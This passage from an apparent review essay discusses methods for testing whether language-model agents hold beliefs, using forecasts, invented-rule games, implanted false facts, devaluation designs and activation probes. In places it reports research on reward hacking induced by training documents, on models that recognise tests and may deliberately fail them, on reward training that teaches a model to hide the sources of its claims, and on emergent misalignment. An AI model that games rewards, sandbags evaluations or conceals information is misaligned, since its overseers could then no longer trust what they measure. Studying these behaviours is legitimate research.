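It also matters how the agent got the information it acts on. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three ways an experiment can put a model into a new state. Suppose an agent delivers goods in a simulated town, and researchers want it to treat one bridge as unsafe. They can use *description*, by stating in the prompt that the bridge is unsafe or by training the agent on examples of people avoiding it. They can use *consequences*, by letting the agent cross and lose its cargo without giving it any text that calls the bridge unsafe. Or they can use *perturbation*,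 by directly changing the model's adjustable values or the numbers it computes as it runs, which Schulz and Scheuber compare to a lesion in an animal's brain.

Describing a state to an agent in text leaves the most room for copying, because the description often suggests the behaviour too. In one experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, chatbots chose their own bets on a losing slot machine. Half of the prompts mentioned that the machine might have hidden patterns, and so described the belief under study. The reasoning that the experimenters scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

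A statement about the bridge in the prompt can also give an agent a real belief, but the agent might avoid the bridge only because it is going along with the prompt, as an actor follows a script. If the agent has only lost cargo, the prompt contains no such statement for it to go along with.

Researchers also need to know where the new state is stored. Schulz and Scheuber recommend starting a new conversation to find out. The effect will disappear if the agent avoids the bridge only while the prompt mentions it, but will persist if training has changed the model's weights.

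### Forecasts from outsiders

In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given only the questionnaire, it scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After it read a story about a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high range, and a relaxation text partly reversed the increase. The model may have been in something like an anxious state, or it may have answered as human writing would lead anyone to expect after such a story.

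Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to measure how much human writing would lead one to expect. In an *independent forecast*, models that know the literature but took no part in the experiment predict its result:

1. The experimenters choose what the tested model will read and what they will measure. They also decide how close a forecast must come to count as a match.
2. They recruit at least two forecasting models from other developers, including one trained before the study appeared, if possible.
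3. They show each forecaster the text and tell it what they will measure. It predicts the result for a healthy adult who has read the text and for a model that has read it, under several wordings of the question.
4. They ask each forecaster whether it already knows the study.
5. They run the experiment many times to see how much the results vary, then publish every forecast beside the result.

The forecasters must be models from other developers, because a copy of the tested model might predict the result correctly just by giving the same answer to a differently worded question. Human experts could also make the forecasts, but they would cost more.

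If the forecasts match the result, the experiment can't distinguish a state from a continuation of familiar text. If the forecasts are wrong and the result repeats across runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model for the cause. A wrong forecast is not by itself evidence of the state, because forecasts can be wrong for other reasons.

Schulz and Scheuber tried the method on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of the rise in GPT-4's score after the stories and the fall after the relaxation texts, though not the score for each text. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was in an anxious state. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on the three models that had made the predictions, Claude's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any of them had predicted. They suggest investigating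 that fall but don't count it as evidence of anxiety.

They also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or put them into comparable states. No study of a model trained on text had measured a forecast. The data from 13 of the studies fit another explanation better, usually because a description or instruction alone could produce at least part of the effect. Nine studies avoided the problem of human text, either because their agents had never learned from any or because every condition received the same input. Two language models coded the studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of them, but no human checked the coding.

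The audit doesn't show how many studies of belief have the same weakness, and the forecasting method needs changes before it can be used to test for belief. Agents usually act sensibly on what they believe, which makes their actions easy to predict. If forecasters read that a bridge is unsafe and that a driver wants to keep the cargo, they will predict a detour. A rule that discounted every predictable result would therefore discard nearly all sensible actions. Schulz and Scheuber accept that their rule can discard genuine matches, but they have not measured how often.

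To test for belief, it would help to have two groups forecast what the agent will do. The first group would read only the agent's instructions and a map, and might predict that it will take the bridge because that is the shortest way. The second would also read the agent's record of lost cargo, and would probably predict a detour. If the agent takes the detour, the first group's mistake shows that general knowledge about bridges was not enough, so the agent's own results must have made a difference. The second group's success shows that a reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the record, which doesn't count against belief because a believer would have drawn it too.

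### Games with rules nobody has written about

Another way to reduce the influence of human examples is to put the agent in a world with invented rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based puzzle games with no instructions and no stated goal. An agent has to try moves to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them.

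AI systems can now solve them too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 99.9% in its best set-up and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

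Suppose one of these games has a tile that turns the player's piece red and a door that lets only red pieces through. If the game was absent from an agent's training data, and the agent discovers these rules and goes to the tile before the door, it isn't repeating what people did in that game. It might still have learned from other games that touching things often unlocks doors. Developers can also train on games made to resemble a benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier tests in the series became vulnerable to this.

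The benchmark measures how well an agent plays, but a test of belief should also check what the agent does when its evidence changes. After the agent has learned about the tile, researchers could show it that a timer had turned the piece red and that the tile had done nothing. An agent that believed the tile changed the colour should then stop going there, while one that had only learned a successful route would keep using it.

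The same games show how easily a test can underestimate an agent. Astra scored only 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it could carry forward notes but not its earlier reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game's leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

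Astra scored higher with a set-up that let it reuse what it had already worked out. The set-up gave it no information about the games, although the title of an article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the set-up with the higher score. A person who forgot every conclusion between moves would also seem never to have reached one, so an agent that fails a test of belief may have formed the belief and then lost it.

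An agent can do well under invented rules by following old habits if those habits happen to work, so researchers can invent rules that go against what people normally do. In a simulated factory, for example, a red lamp might mark the machines that are safe to touch and a green lamp the dangerous ones. The agent isn't told this and has to learn it from what happens when it touches them. Red usually means danger in the human writing it learned from, so an agent acting from habit would touch the green machines, while one that had learned the factory's rule would touch the red ones.

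An agent that failed might have found the rule too hard, so the researchers should also try the task with blue and yellow lamps, which have no strong associations. They could first give the agent ordinary tests of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did before altering an agent's surroundings without changing the difficulty. Even a capable agent with the right belief might make mistakes, as drivers do when they first drive on the other side of the road, so a single failure would be weaker evidence against the belief than a long run of failures.

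### False facts taught by training

Developers can also teach a model something false and see whether it acts on the falsehood or on what people normally write. Most recipes give about 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that put the temperature at 450°F. They used a method that Rowan Wang and colleagues had described earlier that year. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false claim as true, and the model under study then learns to predict them. Slocum and colleagues did this for 24 false claims, ranging from believable to absurd.

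The documents resembled ordinary web pages, but some of the tests required the model to carry out a task with tools. For the baking claim, it might have to write code for a smart oven or build a recipe web page. The trained models usually acted on the false claims, except for the most absurd ones. They also answered questions to which the claims were only indirectly relevant as if the claims were true. One such question is how much a bakery should budget for maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

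A model might put "450" into oven code through little more than an association between two words. A changed maintenance budget is harder to explain by association, because the model has to connect the temperature to wear and the wear to cost. These results count against the idea that agents can only repeat actions from their training examples. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, adds further evidence. Training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to exploit its scoring, without showing it doing so, could increase or decrease how often the model did this.

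Acting on a claim doesn't show that a model believes it. In tool tasks, models acted on a claim whether Slocum and colleagues had trained them on documents containing it or only put it in a persuasive prompt. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, those trained on the documents mostly stuck to the claim, while many of the prompted models gave it up. The same happened when a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

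Holding on to a claim under pressure suggests that the model was doing more than going along with its prompt. But the chimpanzees impressed researchers by changing their minds when their evidence was discredited, and a model that keeps recommending 450°F against good arguments isn't changing its mind. A better test would discredit the source of the claim, perhaps by showing the model that all the documents came from one manufacturer with a faulty thermometer.

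The trained models were also inconsistent. One model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. On a dispositional theory, such a model has only part of the pattern that makes up the belief. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on political conversations changed models' opinions less on questions further from the subject, though it still changed how they did a separate task.

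Later work shows how a test like this can lose its value. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as a fact. One such statement was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model should allow for the altitude when asked to plan a trip to Canada's capital. The researchers counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the statement without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about claims the model had not trained on, the share of such responses rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

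The original model often went along with the false claims too, but it nearly always mentioned where they came from. Sutradhar and Roger then added reward training that penalised any mention of the source. The model began to mention the source less often in other tests as well, and because the measure counted this as a sign of belief, its measured rate of belief went up. But the model could have learned not to mention the prompt without believing the claims any more firmly, and the researchers concede that the measure became harder to trust.

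### A devaluation test for an agent

For an agent, a devaluation test would need something it could learn to get and then learn to avoid. Suppose an agent works at a simulated outpost with two tools, a brillet and a tomber. The brillet makes a resource called sorn, and the tomber makes one called pellam. The instructions tell the agent to earn as many points as it can but don't explain the tools or the resources. The test has three stages:

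1. *Learning the tools.* The agent calls a tool, sees what it has made and loads it into a hopper. Each unit earns a point. Reward training continues until the agent uses both tools fluently.
2. *Spoiling one resource.* The experimenters take the tools away. Units of sorn and pellam now arrive by themselves, and the agent can load them or throw them out. Loading sorn costs a point. The agent never sees its score, which only enters the calculation that adjusts the model. Training continues until the agent reliably throws sorn out.
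3. *Choosing a tool.* In a new conversation, the agent has both tools again. It can call one of them once, or neither, and whatever the tool makes will go straight into the hopper. The agent doesn't see the result, and the experimenters don't train the model on its choice.

An agent that combines the two lessons will call the tomber. It has never lost a point after calling the brillet, so it can't have learned from experience to avoid that tool. If it had learned to call the tools only because calling them was rewarded, it would have no reason to prefer either.

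The experimenters would need to train many copies of the agent separately, because repeated choices by one copy all depend on the same training run. If 16 copies chose at random, 13 or more would pick the right tool only about 1% of the time. They should vary which tool makes which resource, and which resource they spoil, so that a preference for one of the names can't produce the result. After every call, the screen should list both resources, with a 1 beside the resource the tool made and a 0 beside the other. Otherwise the word "sorn" would appear only with the brillet, and the agent's dislike of one word might spread to the other.

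The copies also need equal practice with each tool, which the experimenters could ensure by offering only one tool at a time in the first stage. Practice was unequal in Schulz's experiment, where pairs of identical copies chose their own answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the most rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, compared with 634 for the others, which mainly learned to avoid a small penalty for answering. This difference in practice could have caused any later difference between the copies.

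Four further checks would help interpret the result. Some copies should lose the same number of points in the second stage, but at random, to show whether losses alone make an agent cautious. In separate runs, the experimenters should ask the agent to make some sorn, to find out whether it knows which tool to use. Independent forecasters who see only the third stage should do no better than chance, since the names contain no clues. A told copy, which only reads an account of the first two stages, would show whether reading is enough to produce the same choice.

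The most revealing change would be to instruct the agent, in some runs of the third stage, to lose as many points as possible. An agent that believes the brillet makes sorn, and that sorn costs points, should then call the brillet.

| What the agent does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Calls both tools equally often and can't make sorn on request | It never learned what each tool makes |
| Calls both equally often but can make sorn on request | It acts from habit, or fails to use what it knows |
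| Often calls neither, like copies that lost points at random | Losing points made it generally cautious |
| Calls the tomber even when it is supposed to lose points | It learned to avoid the brillet whatever its aim |
| Calls the tomber to gain points and the brillet to lose them | It combined both lessons with its aim |

An agent can have the relevant information and still choose badly. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) found that language-model agents could encode which action would turn out better without reliably choosing it. Bad choices can also come from a lack of knowledge. In a study by Gillan and colleagues that Schulz and Scheuber describe, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless, and they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Asking the agent to predict the outcome of each action helps to tell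 whether it lacked the information or didn't use it.

It would also be worth comparing briefly trained copies with copies trained for much longer, as Schulz and Scheuber suggest, since long practice is supposed to turn deliberate actions into habits. They warn that the evidence for this in people is poor. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people through extra training and failed each time.

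No one seems to have published a devaluation test of a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber outline one to compare theories of compulsive behaviour, but they have not run it. They think we would learn little from behaviour alone, because an agent could solve such a simple task in many ways, so they would rely mainly on interventions inside the model. The nearest result they mention is from a choice task presented in text, in which GPT-3 showed signs of using information about which actions led to which outcomes to plan.

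Even the result in the last row of the table would not fully rule out the copying explanation. The agent must have learned about brillets from its own results, but it could have learned how to combine two such lessons from people's writing. Forecasters who read a full account of the experiment would easily predict the right choice, but their success would show that the choice was sensible, not whether the agent had the belief.

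A language-model agent receives its experiences largely as text, so it could have solved the test as a written puzzle if the screen had shown each lost point and the whole test had taken place in one conversation. Hiding the score and starting a new conversation avoid much of this problem, though the agent still has to read what each tool makes.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a more radical approach to testing whether models have states that feel good or bad. A model would choose among three buttons without knowing what they do. One would strengthen a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with good and bad states, another would weaken it, and the third would do nothing. The consequence would act on the model directly, without being described in words. A test of belief could use buttons like these in place of the hidden score, if researchers could show that the model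 sought or avoided their effects.

### When the agent recognises the test

Martin Orne described in 1962 how people in psychology experiments sometimes work out what the experimenter expects and then do it. A language model's training data may include descriptions of devaluation tests, so the model could recognise one despite the invented names. It would still need information about which tool makes the costly resource to give the expected answer. A pass would still be evidence that the agent had this information, but weaker evidence that the agent would use it in ordinary work.

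Tests that rely on misleading clues are more vulnerable to an agent recognising the test. An agent that suspects a trick may distrust every clue, including the good ones, and so appear not to understand any of them. It might also fail on purpose. Clinical psychologists detect deliberate failure in memory tests with two possible answers by looking for scores far below chance, which are hard to get without knowing the right answers. Similarly, if most copies of an agent chose the tool that loses points when they were supposed to earn them, they would probably have learned what the tools make, although they might have misunderstood the aim.

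A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model built to study this problem. Experimenters can partly control for it by giving the agent the same choice in several settings, some of which look like tests and some like routine work. If the agent chooses the same way in all of them, its choice probably doesn't depend on recognising a test.

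Experimenters could also try to convince the agent that it is not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger tried using their marked facts to change whether a model thought it was being tested, but this did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. Using this approach in a test of belief is also circular, because the experimenters would have to know that the agent believed what they had told it about its situation before they could trust what the test showed about its other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believed such facts, because its behaviour would look the same if it were only going along with them.

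## Whether evidence from inside the model escapes the problem

An agent that passes a well-designed devaluation test may still have learned from people how to combine two lessons. Birch proposes to deal with gaming by looking at how a system is organised as well as what it does. A language model can learn from human text what a frightened person would say, but learning about brains doesn't change how the model is organised. Some theories hold that consciousness needs a central workspace that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. Researchers can check a model for such a workspace, and what the model writes about its feelings won't affect what they find.

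This answer works less well for belief. Most language models share one basic design, and the same model can take a log to be current in one conversation and out of date in the next. The design may show whether a system can have beliefs at all, but not which beliefs it has. An engineer who opens Block's machine and finds only a list of replies, for example, learns that it can't have any. To find out what a model believes, researchers have to examine the states it goes into as it works, and those states depend on what it learned in training.

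### Reading a state and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. A probe, like the ones that found plans in the Sokoban-playing agent, tries to work out some fact from the activations alone, without seeing the text. Suppose researchers give an agent 1,000 logs, half of them out of date, and record its activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on as it finishes reading each one. The usual kind of probe computes

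score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that out-of-date logs score above zero and current ones below, then test the probe on new logs. If it sorts those correctly too, the activations contain information about a log's age.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares reading a model's activations to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly. It describes a probe that used activations from layer 12 of the model Llama-3-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer available to such a simple probe. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even though its earlier layers distinguished the right one.

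A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers need an *intervention*, which changes the activations but not the text. They could subtract a multiple of the probe's weights from the activations, so that the probe scores an out-of-date log as current, and see whether the agent stays in the payment code. They should also try random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might alter what the agent does.

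Interventions on a model's internal state can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. If an agent leaves the payment code alone only because of a programmer's comment about the log, changing the internal state that represents the date should not affect what it does.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a state inside a model would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They look inside partly because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't suit language models. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them happens and letting the person choose which. A model can't collect the dollar, and may not want it. This reason has less force for agents, which do much more than the text-only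 models Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind. They propose four criteria, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* What researchers decode from the state should mostly be true, on matters where they would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* The decoded beliefs should be consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations of sentences. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
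- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to work out what to produce.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well, but accuracy alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early probe for truth on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had therefore found something other than truth. Researchers can easily add negations to their data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Nearly every sentence that a researcher can confidently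 label as true is also one that most Westerners believe and anyone can check online.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should not treat both as likely. Coherence is also too weak a criterion alone, because what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent too. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use what they had learned about one subject to read its beliefs on another.

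Use is the hardest to test. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive, but the two will say different things. Researchers therefore need to know something about the model's aims to predict what a change to the state should do. Bennett raised the same difficulty about reading beliefs from the behaviour of animals.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Pushing activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did, which supports use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, although earlier work had given some reason to doubt uniformity. The results were especially encouraging in single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens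 to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as a minimal functionalism on which a belief is whatever plays a few basic roles.

Moderate coherence is a shortcoming if the question is whether a model has a particular belief. If a probe classifies "the log is out of date" as true but doesn't reliably classify "the log is not current" as true, it is unclear what the model believes about the log. People are inconsistent too, but rarely about two ways of stating the same simple fact.

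### Information that is present and information that guides action

Whether an agent uses an internal state matters most for the gaming problem, since a state that has no effect on what the agent does can't be the belief behind its action. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this with prompts that suggest conflicting answers. For example, a prompt might say that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer. The researchers treat the final answer as the model's action, and its internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

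They measured how strongly each answer was represented by copying the activations from one point in the model's reasoning into a second run of the same model. In that run, the model was completing a sentence that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". If it went on to write about New York, they counted New York as present at that point. They repeated this across many points and layers and subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one.

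With no false suggestion, the median difference favoured the true answer by 0.45 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.61 in Llama-3.3-70B. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the difference fell to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. Mentioning the false answer without asserting it, as in "New York is a city", lowered the difference only to 0.34 and 0.49, so most of the drop came from the assertion. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia lowered the difference more than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post.

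Yalon and colleagues then took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them at intervals during its reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. The relative scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate varied with the model, the task and which answer they strengthened.

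This is evidence that the representations affect the answer, but two details limit what it shows about belief. A shift counts as a success even if the model still gives the same answer, for instance if the probability of "Paris" drops from 95% to 90%. And the researchers strengthened a representation of New York, not of the claim that New York is the capital of France. Anything that makes New York more prominent might make a model more likely to write the name. A better test would be to ask which river runs through the French capital. A model that had come to believe the false claim should become more likely to answer "the Hudson", even though the researchers had not strengthened a representation of that river.

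An agent can also have information that doesn't determine its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 attempts. Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A statistical model estimated from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation it could move into.

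Their *belief–action gap* is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move according to its decoded belief:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made)

Suppose a probe gives a 75% probability that the agent is next to the door, where moving right is worth 1, and a 25% probability that it is somewhere else, where moving right is worth nothing. Moving up is worth 0.2 in either place. Moving right then has an expected value of 0.75, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.55.

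The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the agent choose at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing, so its moves fitted the decoded belief better after reasoning. The belief itself had become vaguer, though. In new situations, the probes found the agent's exact position 13.1% of the time after reasoning, down from 34.8% before. The comparison is rough, because the researchers estimated the agent's values separately before and after reasoning, and even the better estimate predicted only 45.2% of its moves. The failure is plainer in three cases they describe, where the model chose to walk into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the wall blocked the way.

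Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by editing its activations. They chose a stretch of activations that predicted well how settled the agent's decision was. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8% of the time. But when the researchers added a sentence to the agent's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the agent usually switched to it. They point out that the failed edits don't prove that the agent made no use of the information, since other edits might have worked. The edits also targeted the agent's choice of move, not its estimate of its position, so they don't show whether that estimate guided the choice.

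### Whose belief a probe has found

A model that reads a story about a woman looking for a key needs to track where the key is and where she thinks it is. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* reports that simple probes can decode both the main character's view and that of an observer who knows everything. More attention heads carried the observer's view than the character's. A researcher who finds "third drawer" in a model's activations can't assume that the model takes the key to be there, because the activations may represent where the woman thinks it is.

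A model may even represent a character's belief and the truth in the same place. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* describes experiments on three models in which a value such as "blue" seemed to occupy the same part of the activations whether it was what a character believed or what was true. Swapping the contents between the two cases moved the model's answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped value. A separate mechanism selected whichever of the two the question was about. A probe that read only the shared part would detect "blue" but would not show whether it was the character's belief or the truth.

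Probes for truth do somewhat better at separating a model from a character it plays. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin and applied these probes to claims that people of the time accepted, for example that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. Llama-3.3-70B adopted every character completely when prompted to, and training on 300 answers in character made the outlook it expressed more convincing. But that training raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05.

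The separation wasn't complete, because role play lowered the scores of false claims in general, but less for claims the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may respond to something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If so, a steady reading during role play may show only that the model still represents what people usually write.

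### States that training put there

Training shapes a model's activations as much as its behaviour, so evidence from inside the model may also be open to gaming. Sturgeon and colleagues found that some kinds of training do change probe scores. A more thorough method taught the model a character's outlook from a written description, its own rejected answers and essays in which it described itself as that character. This raised the scores of the outdated claims by 0.124, and the model stood by them 62.3% of the time when challenged, compared with 14.2% after the lighter training. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The two models defended their claims at similar rates,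 but the second model's probe scores rose more than twice as much. The comparison is loose because the claims were different, but it suggests that a probe can detect changes that a test of stubbornness would miss.

A state produced by training can still be a belief, since education produces beliefs too. So the copying explanation also has to deny that the agent has the belief. If researchers find a state that represents the age of the log, changes when the evidence changes, and makes the agent leave the payment code, they have found most of what a representationalist means by the belief, even if the agent acquired it by imitating programmers. Someone who follows Dretske would still ask why training gave the state its control over the action.

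If developers rewarded a model whenever a truth probe gave a reassuring score, the model might learn to change the score without changing whatever the score used to indicate. Even without such a reward, a probe trained on sentences that people have labelled true may detect only the model's representation of what people say.

Researchers can reduce that second risk by using material that people have never discussed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols generated by 40 artificial processes. Each process moved between hidden states, and its current state determined how likely each symbol was. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. Simple probes, trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested on 4,000 others, recovered those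 probabilities from the models' activations.

The models were trained to predict the next symbol, but the probes recovered more information than a forecast of that symbol would contain. For example, two hidden states might make A and B equally likely to come next but lead to different symbols later. A model that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would lose the difference between those states. There was more extra information in the processes where theory predicted more. In one process, the probabilities of the hidden states and the forecasts carry the same information, so no simple probe could tell them apart. These results make it hard to maintain that models track hidden facts only by repeating what people have written about them. But the models may well have learned from human text how to track such things in general, and a probe can't establish that they used the probabilities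 to make their predictions.

### Why behaviour comes back in

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify a belief by examining activations alone. One of their examples is *acceptance*, treating a claim as true for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and plan the case accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, is fairly coherent and can concern any subject, so a state might meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

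An agent might treat a log as current because it was instructed to, and a probe of its activations might well indicate that the log is current. Researchers could learn more about whether the agent believes this or merely accepts it for the task by giving a mistake more serious consequences and seeing whether the agent then checks the date. They could instead train a probe to distinguish belief from acceptance, but they would first need examples of each, and they would have to sort those examples by behaviour.

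Friedman and Duede compare this with an argument in neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists have to watch birds fly before they can work out what feathers contribute. Researchers can likewise measure belief through behaviour before they search for the state inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something can predict its answers to many different questions. It applies the method to screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. If no such number exists, there may be no coherent belief for a probe to find.

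Evidence from inside the model can still be useful even if researchers rely on behaviour to identify a state. People first judged thermometers partly by whether they agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later trusted them over their own sense of touch. Researchers could likewise identify a state in situations where behaviour leaves little doubt, such as tests with invented facts, and then look for it where behaviour is ambiguous. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly suggest that researchers could try to detect false beliefs once their method works on true ones. But if people often write about every situation used to identify the state, the probe will have the same weakness as the behavioural test.

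### A finding with two faces

Birch describes a further difficulty with inner evidence, which he calls the Janus problem after the Roman god with two faces. Suppose that, according to some theory, a certain feature makes a system conscious, and researchers find that feature in a language model. They could conclude either that the model is probably conscious or that the theory must be wrong because it implies that a language model is conscious, and the finding doesn't show which conclusion is right.

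Yalon and colleagues' study can be read either way. They tested one item from a list of possible signs of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew up from neuroscientific theories in 2023. The item requires beliefs that guide action and a strong tendency to update those beliefs by monitoring one's own mental states. To test the second part, the researchers showed the models labelled examples and asked them to classify how strongly they had represented an answer as low, medium or high. In most tests the models did better than the 33% expected by chance, reaching 54% at best. Someone who trusts the theory behind the item can take this as a modest reason to think that the models are conscious, while someone who is sure that they aren't can say that the item is too easy to satisfy. Yalon and colleagues say that meeting it would not prove consciousness.

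The same choice can arise for belief. A thermostat has a state that is usually accurate about the temperature and controls the heating. Most people conclude that belief takes more than one accurate state with one effect, not that the thermostat believes the room is cold. Requirements such as coherence and uniformity help to specify what else belief takes. A sceptic could treat language models the same way and add a new requirement each time a model met the old ones.

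The problem is milder for belief because people agree much more about what beliefs do than about what consciousness does. Attributing a belief to an agent also yields predictions researchers can check. For example, if they change the internal state that represents a log's age, the agent should use the log differently both for this year's repair and for last year's crash. No comparable predictions would settle whether the agent is conscious, and researchers have no generally accepted theory of consciousness from which to derive them.

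The problem remains as hard as before for philosophers who think belief requires conscious experience or the right history. Other disputes are easier to deal with. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time, so a sceptic could insist on stability after a model had met their four criteria. We can judge whether that demand is reasonable without relying on our existing views about language models. If a chimpanzee tracked the food, used what it knew and then forgot it within the hour, hardly anyone would say it had never believed the food was there.
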